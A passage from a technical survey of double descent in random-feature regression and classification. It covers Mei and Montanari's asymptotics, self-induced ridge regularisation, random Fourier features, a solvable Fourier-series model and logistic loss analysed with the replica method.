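| 30 | 0.044 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| ∞ | 0.028 | 0.161 | 0.189 |

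The classical U-shaped error curve reaches its minimum at about 0.7 features per input dimension (N/d ≈ 0.7). Interpolating models have a lower error than this minimum from N/d ≈ 5.7 onwards, and the infinitely wide model has about a fifth of it. But the target here is linear, and ordinary least squares on the d original inputs has an excess error of 0.25, which a ridgeless random-feature model needs about 35d features to match.

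Mei and Montanari prove that the second descent occurs in this model. In the ridgeless limit, the bias and the variance both diverge at N = n and strictly decrease as N grows beyond n. This holds for every activation covered by the theorem and every n/d.

Other well-known conclusions come from plots of the formula at particular parameter values. For example, Mei and Montanari plotted the error against N for the ReLU with n/d = 10, using several fixed values of λ and signal-to-noise ratios of 5 and 1/5. In these plots, every curve has its minimum at very large N. Choosing the best λ for each N removes the peak, so the error falls throughout as N increases.

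The first of these observations does not hold in general, because large width is best for a fixed λ only if that λ suits the noise level. In the example with n/d = 3, if the noise variance is more than about three times the signal variance, the infinitely wide model at λ = 0 has an excess error above r². Always predicting zero is then better than every interpolating model, and the best width is close to zero.

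In the theorem, d goes to infinity with λ fixed, and λ goes to zero only afterwards, so the results strictly concern models that almost interpolate. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the exact minimum-norm fit has the same limiting error, but leave the proof to future work. The simulations with λ = 10⁻⁸ support the conjecture. The infinite-width limit also comes after the limit in d, so "infinitely wide" here means N much larger than any fixed multiple of d.

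### Self-induced regularisation and the critical ratio

In linear regression with many noisy inputs, measurement errors acted as a built-in ridge penalty. Here the nonlinear part of the activation does the same, and its size is easy to calculate in the wide limit.

Consider the kernel of an infinitely wide model at two inputs x and x′, and let t = x·x′/d. The kernel is μ₀² + μ₁²t plus terms in t², t³ and so on, whose coefficients add up to μ\*². For two different training inputs, t is of order 1/√d, so the higher powers are negligible. For an input paired with itself, t = 1 and every term counts. The nonlinear part of the activation therefore contributes only to the diagonal. If X is the matrix with one input per row, the kernel matrix is approximately

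μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ\*²I,

plus a constant that only affects the intercept.

A prediction at a new input uses the kernel between different inputs, where only the linear part survives. So the infinitely wide model is equivalent to ridge regression on the d original inputs. In the scaling of the linear regression section, its penalty is

(d/n)/ζ² + λ/μ₁².

The first term is the self-induced penalty, which remains at λ = 0. The best penalty for isotropic linear regression is (d/n)(τ²/r²), or (d/n)/ρ. Adding a positive λ helps when ρ is below ζ², because the self-induced penalty is then too weak. If ρ is above ζ², the penalty is already too strong and the best nonnegative λ is zero.

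The paper expresses the critical signal-to-noise ratio in a more complicated way that appears to depend on the sample size. In the notation used here, it is

ρ\* = (c² + c)/(q + (q − 1)c),

where c solves c/(1 + c) + c/ζ² = q. Multiplying that equation by ζ²(1 + c) and rearranging gives c² + c = ζ²(q + (q − 1)c). Hence ρ\* = ζ² for every sample size. (The displayed inequalities in the December 2020 version of the paper are reversed, but its text and proof agree that zero ridge is best above the critical ratio.)

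For the ReLU the critical ratio is about 2.75, so zero ridge is best if the linear part accounts for more than roughly 73% of the variance of the labels. The numerical example has ρ = 2, which is below the critical ratio, so a positive penalty is best. The best value is λ ≈ 0.011, but it reduces the error of the infinitely wide model only from 0.189 to 0.186.

This equivalence also supports the conclusion drawn from the plots that, for ρ at or below ζ², no finite width improves on an infinitely wide random-feature model with the right λ. When the direction of β is unknown and the noise is Gaussian, no method has a lower average error than ridge regression on the original inputs with the best penalty, and the infinitely wide model attains that error. Above ζ², the wide model can do worse than ridge regression on the original inputs. With n/d = 3 and no label noise, the infinitely wide ReLU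 model has an error of 0.028 at λ = 0, whereas least squares on the original inputs recovers the target exactly. Zero is the best nonnegative penalty in this case because the model already shrinks its coefficients too much, and a negative λ would do better.

Gradient descent started from zero converges to the ridgeless solution, and stopping it early acts roughly like a positive λ. The critical ratio therefore also indicates when training to convergence is a good idea.

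A ridge penalty of zero can also be best when the training data include gradients. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models fitted to the target's values and to projections of its gradient at the training inputs. They identified settings in which the best model interpolates noisy values and noisy gradients. Each gradient measurement adds an equation to fit, which moves the interpolation threshold. The gradient data help mainly below this threshold, and for very wide models they do not improve the prediction of function values. Part of the derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and Fisher and colleagues checked the results against simulations.

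### Where the variance comes from

Mei and Montanari redraw only the label noise, so their bias includes any error caused by an unlucky draw of the weights or the training inputs. This is why it diverges at the threshold. Adlam and Pennington argued for a finer split in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020), and such a split is easy to see in the ridgeless formula above the threshold.

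Fix the training data and think of each feature as a random function of the input, drawn along with its weight vector. Suppose these functions are Gaussian. The values of feature j at the n training inputs then determine its value at a new input up to an independent error eⱼ with mean zero, and the best prediction from those values is the one the kernel machine would make. Adding up the features with their fitted coefficients gives

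prediction = prediction of the infinitely wide model + Σⱼ aⱼeⱼ.

The first term does not depend on the weights. The second is pure fluctuation, with variance proportional to ‖a‖². Just above the threshold, the exact fit requires very large coefficients, so the fluctuation is also very large.

Real features are not Gaussian, but in the proportional limit this argument reproduces the exact formula. The fluctuation due to the weights has variance

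[r²(1 − b) + τ²] n/(N − n),

which is everything in the error that depends on N. With n/d = 3, N/d = 6 and the same signal and noise as before, the excess error of 0.834 splits as follows.

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.645 |
| Label noise, in the wide limit | 0.161 |
| Random training inputs | 0.007 |
| Bias that remains after averaging over all three | 0.021 |

The last entry is r²(1 − b)², which is the same for every N above n. With this definition the bias has no peak, and the second descent is entirely a decline in the variance due to the weights.

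Averaging the predictions of M models, trained on the same data with independently drawn weights, reduces that variance without making the models wider. The models share the kernel prediction, and averaging divides the variance of the fluctuations by M. Averaging ten models with N/d = 6 gives an error of about 0.253. A single model matches this with 33d features, whereas the ten models have 60d in total. A single wide model therefore uses its features more efficiently than an ensemble in this setting, but both approach the same limit of 0.189. Neither can remove the effect of the label noise, because every model in the ensemble fits the same wrong labels.

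### Features that are themselves noisy

The nonlinear remainder only resembles noise, since it is a fixed function of the input once the weights are drawn. *Benign Overfitting and Noisy Features* (Li, Su and Sejdinovic, 2021) considers features with real noise, which may come from imperfect measurements or be added deliberately. Each of the N features receives an independent error of variance σ₀²/N. These errors add about σ₀² times the identity to the kernel matrix, as the measurement errors did in the latent-factor model. Even if the original eigenvalues decay quickly, the noise gives them the flat tail that benign overfitting requires in linear regression.

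Li and colleagues let σ₀² shrink like a power of N and bound the variance of the minimum-norm fit by a constant times τ²N/n². Their bound on the bias also goes to zero if N is large enough compared with m/√n, where m is the number of directions in the kernel. With a width such as N = n^(3/2), the excess error can therefore go to zero while the model interpolates noisy labels.

This result covers data of any dimension and makes few assumptions about their distribution, but it gives only upper bounds, whereas the theorem on the sphere gives exact errors. It also assumes that the true function is an exact linear combination of the noisy features, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption when N is small. The variance bound grows again once N exceeds the order of n², which they interpret as the error rising again. In the ridgeless model on the sphere, however, the error falls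 for all N above n. An important difference between the settings is that the self-induced penalty μ\*² stays the same as N grows, whereas the penalty from the added noise shrinks.

### An exact comparison with uniform-convergence bounds

Classical learning theory bounds the test error of a fitted model by considering all the models that training might have produced. A uniform-convergence bound is the largest gap between test and training error over a class of functions, such as those whose coefficients have at most a certain norm. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021) computed this largest gap exactly for random features in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, so they could compare the best possible bound of this kind with the true error.

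They considered all coefficient vectors whose squared norm is at most α times that of the minimum-norm fit, with α = 1.5 in their main plots. They then computed the classical bound over this ball and a more recent kind of bound, the largest test error of any model in the ball that fits the training data exactly. The table shows how the error and both bounds, measured relative to the irreducible noise, behave in the wide limit as n/d becomes large.

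| | No label noise | Label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the minimum-norm fit | constant | grows like n/d |
| Excess error of that fit | falls like (d/n)² | falls like d/n |
| Worst interpolating model in the ball | falls like d/n | constant |
| Classical uniform bound | falls like (d/n)^(1/2) | grows like (n/d)^(1/2) |

Yang and colleagues obtained these rates by fitting straight lines to the exact formulas on logarithmic axes. The rates for the excess error also follow directly from E∞. When n/d is large, c is close to ζ²n/d, so the bias is about r²(d/(ζ²n))² and the noise contributes about τ²d/n, as in ordinary least squares on d inputs. If the target is linear, N is much larger than n, and n is much larger than d, the excess error therefore vanishes even though the model nearly interpolates noisy labels. In this regime, the random-feature model approaches benign overfitting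 in the strict sense. Any nonlinear part of the target would still leave an error of η².

With noisy labels, the classical bound becomes useless as the sample grows, while the true error goes to zero. Most directions of the kernel matrix have an eigenvalue near μ\*², so fitting the label noise adds about (n/d)τ²/μ\*² to the squared norm, and the norm ball that the bound covers has to grow with the sample. Yang and colleagues find that the bound behaves like the squared norm divided by (n/d)^(1/2), so it grows too. Restricting the bound to interpolating models keeps it finite, but some interpolating models in the ball have an excess error that does not vanish. A proof of benign overfitting in this model therefore has to use some property of the minimum-norm fit beyond interpolation and a small norm.

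The bounds are more informative about width. At a fixed sample size, the true error and both bounds approach their infinite-width limits at the rate 1/N, so the bounds correctly predict that adding features helps. The theorem behind these comparisons relies on two assumptions that Yang and colleagues state without proof. The first is that certain random matrices are well conditioned. The second concerns the logarithm of a determinant, which they use much as Mei and Montanari do. They assume that its large-d limit can be interchanged with its derivatives and with the limit in which an auxiliary variable goes to zero. Simulations with d = 200, n = 300 and N = 500 were consistent with the formulas.

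## Random Fourier features

Mei and Montanari's theorem assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere. For cosine and sine features, *A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features* (Liao, Couillet and Mahoney, 2020) derives a similar formula that can be evaluated on the actual training and test data.

To build the features, draw N frequency vectors w₁, …, w_N with independent standard normal coordinates and map each input x to the 2N numbers cos(wⱼ·x) and sin(wⱼ·x). Here N counts frequencies, so the model has 2N coefficients and its interpolation threshold is at 2N = n. (In the MNIST experiment of 2018, N counted features, so the threshold was at N = n.) For two inputs x and x′, the average product of their features is

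(1/N) Σⱼ [cos(wⱼ·x) cos(wⱼ·x′) + sin(wⱼ·x) sin(wⱼ·x′)] = (1/N) Σⱼ cos(wⱼ·(x − x′)).

Each wⱼ·(x − x′) is normal with mean zero and variance ‖x − x′‖², so its cosine has mean exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). The average therefore tends to this Gaussian kernel as N grows.

### Why the Gaussian kernel is a poor approximation

Let K be the n × n matrix of Gaussian kernel values at the training inputs, and let K_N be its approximation from averaging over N random frequencies. Each entry of K_N − K is of order 1/√N. But ridge regression inverts the whole matrix, so the error should be measured by the spectral norm of K_N − K, which is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. This norm can be as large as n times the largest entry, so if n grows along with N, the norm may not go to zero even though every entry does.

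Counting ranks shows that this happens. K_N is built from 2N features, so if 2N < n it has at least n − 2N zero eigenvalues. If the inputs also have length one and are nearly perpendicular, the eigenvalues of K are at least about 1 − 2/e ≈ 0.26, so the norm of K_N − K is at least about 0.26 however large n is. Sample covariance matrices have the same problem, even with plenty of data. Liao and colleagues note that with 100 Gaussian samples per dimension and identity covariance, the spectral error is still about 20%.

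### The corrected kernel

The Gaussian kernel is the sum of a cosine part and a sine part, K = K_cos + K_sin. Their entries are exp(−(‖x‖² + ‖x′‖²)/2) times cosh(x·x′) and sinh(x·x′) respectively. Let Z be the n × 2N matrix of features. The fit depends on Z through the matrix Q = (ZZᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹, called the resolvent. Liao and colleagues prove that when n, d and N grow in proportion and λ > 0, the average of Q over the random frequencies approaches

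Q̄ = [(N/n)(K_cos/(1 + δ_cos) + K_sin/(1 + δ_sin)) + λI]⁻¹,

where δ_cos = tr(K_cos Q̄)/n and δ_sin = tr(K_sin Q̄)/n.

This time the difference does go to zero in spectral norm. The two equations for the corrections have a unique positive solution, which can be computed by simple iteration.

The corrections come from the overlap between features. Adding a feature with values u at the training inputs changes the inverse by a term that a standard identity shows is divided by 1 + uᵀQu/n, where Q is the resolvent without that feature. In high dimensions uᵀQu/n barely fluctuates, and its typical value is δ_cos for a cosine and δ_sin for a sine. As the number of frequencies per sample grows, both corrections go to zero and the kernel reduces to the ordinary Gaussian kernel.

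The threshold follows from these equations in one step. Set λ = 0, multiply Q̄ by its own inverse and take the trace:

δ_cos/(1 + δ_cos) + δ_sin/(1 + δ_sin) = n/N.

Both fractions are below one, so a finite solution requires 2N > n, and both corrections go to infinity as 2N falls to n. If the two corrections were equal, they would multiply the kernel by 1 − n/(2N), which is 0.75 at 2N = 4n and 0.09 at 2N = 1.1n. When 2N < n, ZZᵀ is singular, and the corrections grow like 1/λ as λ goes to zero.

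The training error equals λ²yᵀQ²y/n, and Q² is minus the derivative of Q with respect to λ, so the error's limit follows from differentiating yᵀQ̄y with respect to λ. In the limit λ → 0, the training error falls continuously to zero as 2N increases to n, and remains zero for larger N.

The limiting test error has two parts. The first is the squared error of kernel ridge regression with the corrected kernel, which gives the average prediction over the random frequencies. The second is the variance of the predictions around that average. This variance contains the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix whose determinant shrinks in proportion to λ at 2N = n, so it diverges in the ridgeless limit unless the test inputs are almost identical to the training inputs. The training error contains the same inverse, but a factor of λ² keeps it at zero. As in the model on the sphere, the peak comes from the random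 weights.

If N/n grows with λ fixed, the test error tends to that of the minimum-norm fit with the Gaussian kernel, whatever λ is. This is because the matrix ZZᵀ grows with N, so a fixed λ has the same effect as adding λn/N to the diagonal of K_N. Widening the model therefore also weakens its regularisation, whereas Mei and Montanari increased their penalty with N to keep its effect constant.

### Tests on images

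Liao and colleagues compared the formulas with models trained to separate the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, using labels of ±1. With n = 1,000 and N between 250 and 2,000, the training errors matched the formula almost perfectly over a wide range of λ. Predictions from the uncorrected Gaussian kernel were far off, especially for N < n.

The test-error experiments used n = 500 and four penalties. At λ = 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, the error peaked at 2N = n and then fell again. At λ = 0.2, roughly the best value, and at λ = 10, it fell steadily with N. For each penalty, the lowest error was in the overparameterised range, and the lowest over all N and λ came from a very wide model with a positive penalty. These results support a second descent and the use of wide models, but not setting the penalty to zero. Some of the benefit of width at λ = 10 may arise because the penalty weakens as N grows.

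The peak also appeared on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Kannada-MNIST (digits in the Kannada script), with 500 training images from two classes. Another experiment, exactly at the threshold (n = 1,024 and N = 512), used copies of the training images with added Gaussian noise as test images. For small λ, the test error stayed close to the training error, near zero, until the total variance of the added noise exceeded λ, and then grew in proportion to the variance.

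### What the assumptions exclude

Liao and colleagues describe their result as "valid with almost no specific assumption on the data distribution". They can assume so little mainly because they treat the data as fixed and average only over the frequencies. Computing the limiting test error requires the test labels. The formula then predicts how the error on those data depends on N and λ, but not how it changes with more data, so it cannot establish benign overfitting in the strict sense.

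The theorem also requires the spectral norm of the matrix X of training inputs to stay bounded as n grows. If all the inputs share a mean m, that norm is at least about √n‖m‖, so the mean must shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, as must the distance between two class means. If the inputs keep a fixed typical length, no single direction can carry a fixed share of the variance, which excludes data dominated by a few strong hidden factors. Rescaling such data to bound the norm would shrink the inputs to lengths of order 1/√n, making the features nearly constant or linear.

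"Bounded" has no definite meaning for a single finite data set. Liao and colleagues centred and rescaled the images to bring them close to satisfying the assumption. The good fit is evidence that the formula is accurate for such data at these sizes, but it does not verify the assumption.

The test-error theorem also requires that the training inputs come from a fixed number of classes and that, within each class, every 1-Lipschitz function of the input stays close to its mean with high probability. (A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two inputs differ by at most the distance between them.) Gaussian vectors and 1-Lipschitz transformations of them, such as images from some generative networks, satisfy the second condition, but heavy-tailed inputs do not.

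The other condition limits the difference between the average features of the training and test inputs. Over the frequencies, a sine feature averages to zero and a cosine feature averages to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so test inputs with systematically larger or smaller norms than the training inputs, for instance because of a change in image contrast, violate the condition. Test inputs may be exact or slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs.

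Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, proved a similar formula for a broad class of activation functions, again with the training and test data held fixed. They also require bounded data matrices, and assume that the feature matrices have bounded norms on average and that every feature has mean zero. Sines have mean zero but cosines do not, so the theorem does not cover the usual cosine-and-sine model. With sine features and 1,500 training images, their formula closely matched the test errors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

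### Eigenvalue bounds for finite samples

The peak at the threshold comes from very small eigenvalues, which Chen and Schaeffer (2021), in *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices*, bounded for finite n and N. They used one complex feature exp(iwⱼ·x) per frequency, which puts the threshold at N = n. Their inputs and frequencies are Gaussian, with variances γ² and s² per coordinate. Let A be the n × N feature matrix and A\* its conjugate transpose. For n above 25, one version of their theorem puts every eigenvalue of AA\*/N between 0.25 and 1.75 with probability at least 98%, provided that

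N ≥ 64 n log(200n) and (1 + 4γ²s²)^(d/4) ≥ 40n.

The same result holds below the threshold with n and N exchanged. At N = n, the smallest eigenvalue is on average at most about 1/N when d is large, while the largest is at least 2 − 1/N. The matrix is therefore badly conditioned at N = n, but well conditioned once N and n differ by a logarithmic factor.

The constants are conservative. For n = 1,000, the first condition requires about 780 features per sample, whereas four per sample would keep the smallest eigenvalue near 0.25 if the entries of A were independent.

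The second condition matters more because it forces the average kernel value between two different inputs below 1/(40n), so the kernel matrix is close to the identity. An infinitely wide model then predicts almost zero at a typical new input. The low kernel similarity between inputs makes the matrix easy to invert, but it is bad for learning.

This also weakens the test-error bounds that Chen and Schaeffer derive from the eigenvalues. They consider targets of the form ∫α(w) exp(iw·x) dw, where |α(w)| is at most M times the probability density of the frequencies. For noiseless labels, their bound for the minimum-norm fit is at best of order M²/√n. But the second condition also limits the mean square of any such target to at most M²/(40n), so for large n, always predicting zero has a smaller error than the bound guarantees for the fitted model. With noisy labels, the bound contains a term that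 grows like √n, so it cannot show that fitting the noise is harmless.

Their simulations are more favourable to overparameterisation than the theorem. With n = 100 inputs in three dimensions and a linear target, the condition number and the test error both peaked at N = n, and the test error was lowest at some N > n, with or without label noise. The simulations are far from satisfying the second condition, since (1 + 4γ²s²)^(d/4) is only about 1.3.

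*Concentration of Random Feature Matrices in High-Dimensions* (2022) reports simulations with 100 samples and widely spread frequencies, in which the singular values lay between about 0.5 and 2 once d reached 6. *Regularized Random Fourier Features and Finite Element Reconstruction for Operator Learning* (2025) contains another concentration theorem that depends on N/n.

### A Fourier series with an exact error curve

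Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, studied a one-dimensional model that can be solved by hand. The inputs lie on a grid of D equally spaced points on a circle, and the target function is a sum of D complex exponentials, one for each frequency the grid can represent. Its coefficients are random and uncorrelated, each with variance 1/D. Each point enters the training set with probability n/D, and each frequency enters the model with probability N/D. Least squares determines the coefficients of the included frequencies, using the minimum-norm solution above the threshold N = n, and the remaining coefficients are set to zero.

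The error is the squared distance between the true and fitted coefficients. It equals the total squared error over all D points, including the training points, and excludes label noise. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

The 2019 analysis covers noiseless labels and N > n. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, added the other side of the threshold and label noise of total variance τ² over the grid, so that τ² is the ratio of noise to signal. As D, n and N grow with ν = n/D and π = N/D fixed, the error converges to

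1 − 2π + (1 + τ²) π(1 − π)/(ν − π) if N < n,

1 − 2ν + (1 + τ²) ν(1 − ν)/(π − ν) if N > n.

The 2019 formula has N/(N − n) where it should have D/(N − n), though the two agree at N = D. Xu and colleagues also corrected the earlier proof's assumption that every choice of points and frequencies gives a full-rank matrix. With D = 4, for example, the features with frequencies 0 and 2 take identical values at the points 0 and 2, so the resulting matrix does not have full rank. Such cases do not affect the limit.

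Suppose the training set contains 80% of the points.

| N/D | Error, no noise | Error, τ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (predict zero) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Without noise, the best model below the threshold has an error of 0.8 and the best one above it has an error of 0.2, both lower than the zero predictor's. With noise of twice the signal variance, the second descent still occurs, but it ends at an error of 1.8. Below the threshold, the error rises as soon as frequencies are added, so the best model there uses none.

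At the endpoint N = D, the full set of exponentials is orthogonal, so the minimum-norm fit copies the observed label at each training point and predicts zero everywhere else. Its error is therefore (1 − ν) + τ²ν. No linear method can do better at the unobserved points, because the function values at different points are uncorrelated. The second descent in this model is a return to predicting zero at new points, after smaller models have made worse predictions there. The error is as low as 0.2 only because the average includes the training points.

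This interpretation also explains when the large model has lower error. Copying a label gives an error of τ² relative to the signal, and predicting zero gives an error of 1. Subtracting Xu and colleagues' formulas for the lowest error on each side of the threshold shows that, for every ratio n/D below 1, the best interpolating model has lower error than the best non-interpolating model when τ² < 1 and higher error when τ² > 1. Which model is better therefore depends only on the noise in this range, although Xu and colleagues describe the comparison as depending on the sampling ratio too.

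A ridge penalty changes the result for noisy labels. At N = D, it simply shrinks the copied labels, and the best shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + τ²). For τ² = 2, this factor reduces the error from 1.8 to 0.73, below that of the zero predictor. Even with strong noise, the error is then lowest at large width with a nonzero ridge penalty.

Random selection of the frequencies also favours large models. In the same paper, Belkin and colleagues studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where they compared random selection with "prescient" selection, which adds the variables in decreasing order of their true coefficients. One of their examples has 100 variables, 40 samples, squared coefficients proportional to 1/j² with sum 1, and noise variance 0.04. Their exact formula gives a test error, including label noise, of about 0.12 for the 14 strongest variables and 0.67 for all 100, so knowing in advance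 which variables matter helps far more here than overparameterisation.

Assuming that the function is smooth requires less prior knowledge. In *Overparameterization and generalization error*, Xie, Chou and colleagues (2020) derived exact errors for Fourier series fitted to equidistant samples, using both plain least squares and a weighted version that favours smooth functions. Observed points on a smooth function carry information about nearby points, unlike those on a function with equally strong coefficients at all frequencies.

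## Logistic regression and other generalised linear models on random features

The exact formulas so far all concern the square loss, for which the fitted coefficients have an explicit formula. Logistic regression has no such formula, so its error is not a simple function of the feature matrix. In *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) used a heuristic method from statistical physics to derive the limiting error for any convex loss with a ridge penalty. Later proofs cover a large class of these models.

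### The model and its two readings

Each input x has d independent standard normal coordinates. The label depends on the input only through the true score u = β·x, where β is an unknown vector of length one. In the classification experiments of Gerace and colleagues, the label is simply the sign of u, without noise. The learner computes N features from weight vectors wⱼ of length about √d and fits the score

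s(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d)

by minimising

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, s(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖a‖²,

where ℓ is the chosen loss. The predicted class is the sign of s. As before, n, d and N go to infinity in proportion.

This can be read as the random-feature model with a general loss, where x is the observed input and N is the width of the model. It can also be read as the hidden manifold model, which Goldt, Mézard, Krzakala and Zdeborová introduced in 2019 and which treats x as hidden and the N features as the data. An image has many more pixels than there are independent ways for its content to vary, so a more realistic data model has a few latent coordinates that determine both the pixels and the label. In this reading, the learner is a linear classifier on N-dimensional data that lie on a curved d-dimensional surface.

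The two readings share the same mathematics, but N means something different in each. In the random-features reading, increasing N makes the model bigger and leaves the data unchanged, whereas in the hidden-manifold reading it means recording more pixels of the same objects, as in the latent-factor model of linear regression.

### From two Gaussian scores to an error rate

The analysis relies on the Gaussian equivalence that Mei and Montanari found for the square loss. The claim is that for other losses too, the limiting errors stay the same if we replace feature j by

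μ₀ + μ₁wⱼ·x/√d + μ\*gⱼ,

with the same constants as before and fresh standard normal gⱼ for each input. For σ = sign the constants are μ₀ = 0, μ₁² = 2/π ≈ 0.64 and μ\*² ≈ 0.36. For the error function erf, a smooth S-shaped curve, they are μ₀ = 0, μ₁² ≈ 0.42 and μ\*² ≈ 0.04.

Suppose that μ₀ = 0, and let v = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ/√d. The fitted score of a new input is then μ₁v·x plus independent Gaussian noise of variance μ\*²‖a‖². So the true score u and the fitted score s are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The variance of u is one, and the other two entries of the covariance matrix are

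M = E[us] = μ₁β·v and Q = E[s²] = μ₁²‖v‖² + μ\*²‖a‖².

The N fitted coefficients therefore affect the test error only through β·v, ‖v‖² and ‖a‖². Physicists call such quantities overlaps. If the target is u itself, the squared error is 1 + Q − 2M. If the label is the sign of u, the classification error is

arccos(M/√Q)/π.

The signs of the two scores can be represented by the signs of a random direction's inner products with two fixed unit vectors in the plane, at an angle θ whose cosine is the correlation M/√Q. The signs differ when the random direction falls in either of two wedges of angle θ, so the probability of opposite signs is 2θ/2π = θ/π.

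This error depends on the nonlinear remainder as well as the angle between v and β. The remainder adds μ\*²‖a‖² to Q, which lowers the correlation even when v points exactly along β. Gerace and colleagues' comment that the error depends only on the angle is therefore not quite right.

The square loss is a useful test case because the formulas from the previous sections still apply. Under this loss, the label sign(u) behaves like the linear target √(2/π)u with noise of variance 1 − 2/π. The table shows the resulting classification error for σ = sign and n/d = 3.

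| N/n | Correlation of u and s, λ → 0 | Error, λ → 0 | Error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ∞ | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At N = n the variance Q of the fitted score diverges while M stays finite, so the correlation drops to zero and the classifier does no better than chance. In regression the same divergence makes the error infinite. The best ridge penalty removes the peak in the error, and the widest model has the lowest error with or without the penalty.

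The best penalty in the last row is zero because the sign function happens to be both the labelling rule and the activation. The signal-to-noise ratio of the labels therefore equals ζ² = μ₁²/μ\*² ≈ 1.75, the critical ratio at which self-induced regularisation has exactly the right strength.

### What the saddle-point equations determine

For other losses, Gerace and colleagues obtain the overlaps by solving ten saddle-point equations in ten unknowns. Half of the equations describe how the loss acts on a single training sample, and the other half describe how the features and the penalty combine the effects of all the samples.

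Take a training sample with label y, and let ω be the score it would receive from a model fitted without it. Adding the sample to the training set moves its score to the value z that minimises

(z − ω)²/(2V) + ℓ(y, z).

The first term penalises changes to the coefficients. V, one of the quantities to solve for, measures how easily the score at one input can change without disturbing the rest of the fit. For the square loss ½(y − z)², the score moves a fraction V/(1 + V) of the way from ω to y, so the model approaches interpolation as V grows.

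With V = 4 and y = 1, a score of 0 moves to 0.80 under the square loss and to 1.04 under the logistic loss. A score of 3, already correct by a wide margin, moves back to 1.40 under the square loss but stays almost unchanged, at 3.16, under the logistic loss. The square loss therefore uses some of the model's flexibility on samples that the model already classifies correctly.

The loss enters the equations only through three averages over ω and y: the mean squared size of these moves, their correlation with the true score, and their sensitivity to ω. The remaining equations use these averages to update V and the overlaps, given λ, the constants μ₁ and μ\*, and the eigenvalues of the matrix formed from the weight vectors. To solve the equations, one starts from a guess and alternates between computing the averages and updating V and the overlaps until the values converge. The equations have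 a single solution when the loss is convex and λ > 0. For the square loss and Gaussian weights, the result agrees with the theorem of Mei and Montanari.

### The replica method

Gerace and colleagues derived these equations with the replica method, which uses a probability distribution over coefficient vectors a with density proportional to exp(−tL(a)), where L is the training objective. As t grows, this distribution concentrates on the minimiser of L. The logarithm of its normalising constant Z gives the minimum of L, and the same calculation also gives the overlaps.

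The hard part is averaging log Z over random training sets. For a whole number r, averaging Zʳ is much easier, because it describes r copies (replicas) of the coefficient vector that share one training set. After averaging over the data, the replicas interact only through their overlaps. When N is large, the integral over the overlaps is dominated by the point where its exponent is stationary, which gives the saddle-point equations their name. The last step treats r as continuous and lets it go to zero, where (Zʳ − 1)/r tends to log Z.

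A formula derived for whole numbers r need not remain correct near zero. Gerace and colleagues also assume Gaussian equivalence for all the replicas at once. This requires a "balance condition", under which certain sums of products of coefficients and weights stay bounded, so that no small group of features dominates the score. They also assume that all replicas are statistically alike, which is safe here because a strictly convex objective has only one minimiser, but can fail for non-convex losses.

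### Where the logistic peak lies

Gerace and colleagues first checked the formula in a simulation with d = 200, n = 600, σ = sign, the logistic loss and λ = 10⁻³. They fitted the model once to the real features and once to the Gaussian features that replace them. In both cases the training loss and test error matched the formula closely over a range of widths.

They then compared the square and logistic losses at n/d = 3 and λ = 10⁻⁴. With the square loss, the test error peaked at N = n, as in the table. With the logistic loss, it peaked at a much smaller width, where the training data first become linearly separable. From that width on, the logistic loss can approach zero as the coefficients grow. This width is smaller because separating the data only requires giving n scores the right sign, which takes fewer than the n features needed to solve n equations exactly.

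How many fewer depends on how much the features reveal about the labels. If they reveal nothing, a classical result of Cover (1965) puts the threshold at N = n/2. In general, let T be the label times the best linear estimate of u from the N features, rescaled to variance one, and let Z now be an independent standard normal variable. The criterion that Candès and Sur proved for logistic regression on Gaussian inputs then says that the data are separable once N/n exceeds

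the minimum over t of E[max(0, Z − tT)²].

If the features carry no information, T is symmetric, the minimum is at t = 0, and the value is 1/2, as Cover found. With σ = sign and sign labels, the threshold is at N/n ≈ 0.44 for n/d = 1, 0.37 for n/d = 3 and 0.26 for n/d = 10. As n/d grows, the threshold width increases relative to d, so the features at the threshold capture more of the true score. Gerace and colleagues found the same downward trend from 1/2 with their own equations.

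The logistic peak is also lower. As λ → 0 with n/d = 3, the error at the separability threshold is about 0.37, whereas the square loss reaches 0.50 at its own peak. At that smaller width, however, the square loss has an error of only 0.34. This fits the observation of Gerace and colleagues that the logistic loss does better than the square loss everywhere except in a small region around its peak. (Beyond the threshold, the logistic fit with vanishing λ approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the subject of the next section.)

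For very wide models with the best λ, the reported errors are about 0.17 with the square loss and 0.16 with the logistic loss. The square-loss figure agrees with the table at ten features per sample, although the error still falls slightly as more features are added. Choosing a loss designed for classification therefore helps only a little in this example, much less than avoiding the peak. These experiments show a second descent and the advantage of width, but they do not test benign overfitting in the strict sense, because the labels contain no noise.

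### Orthogonal weight vectors

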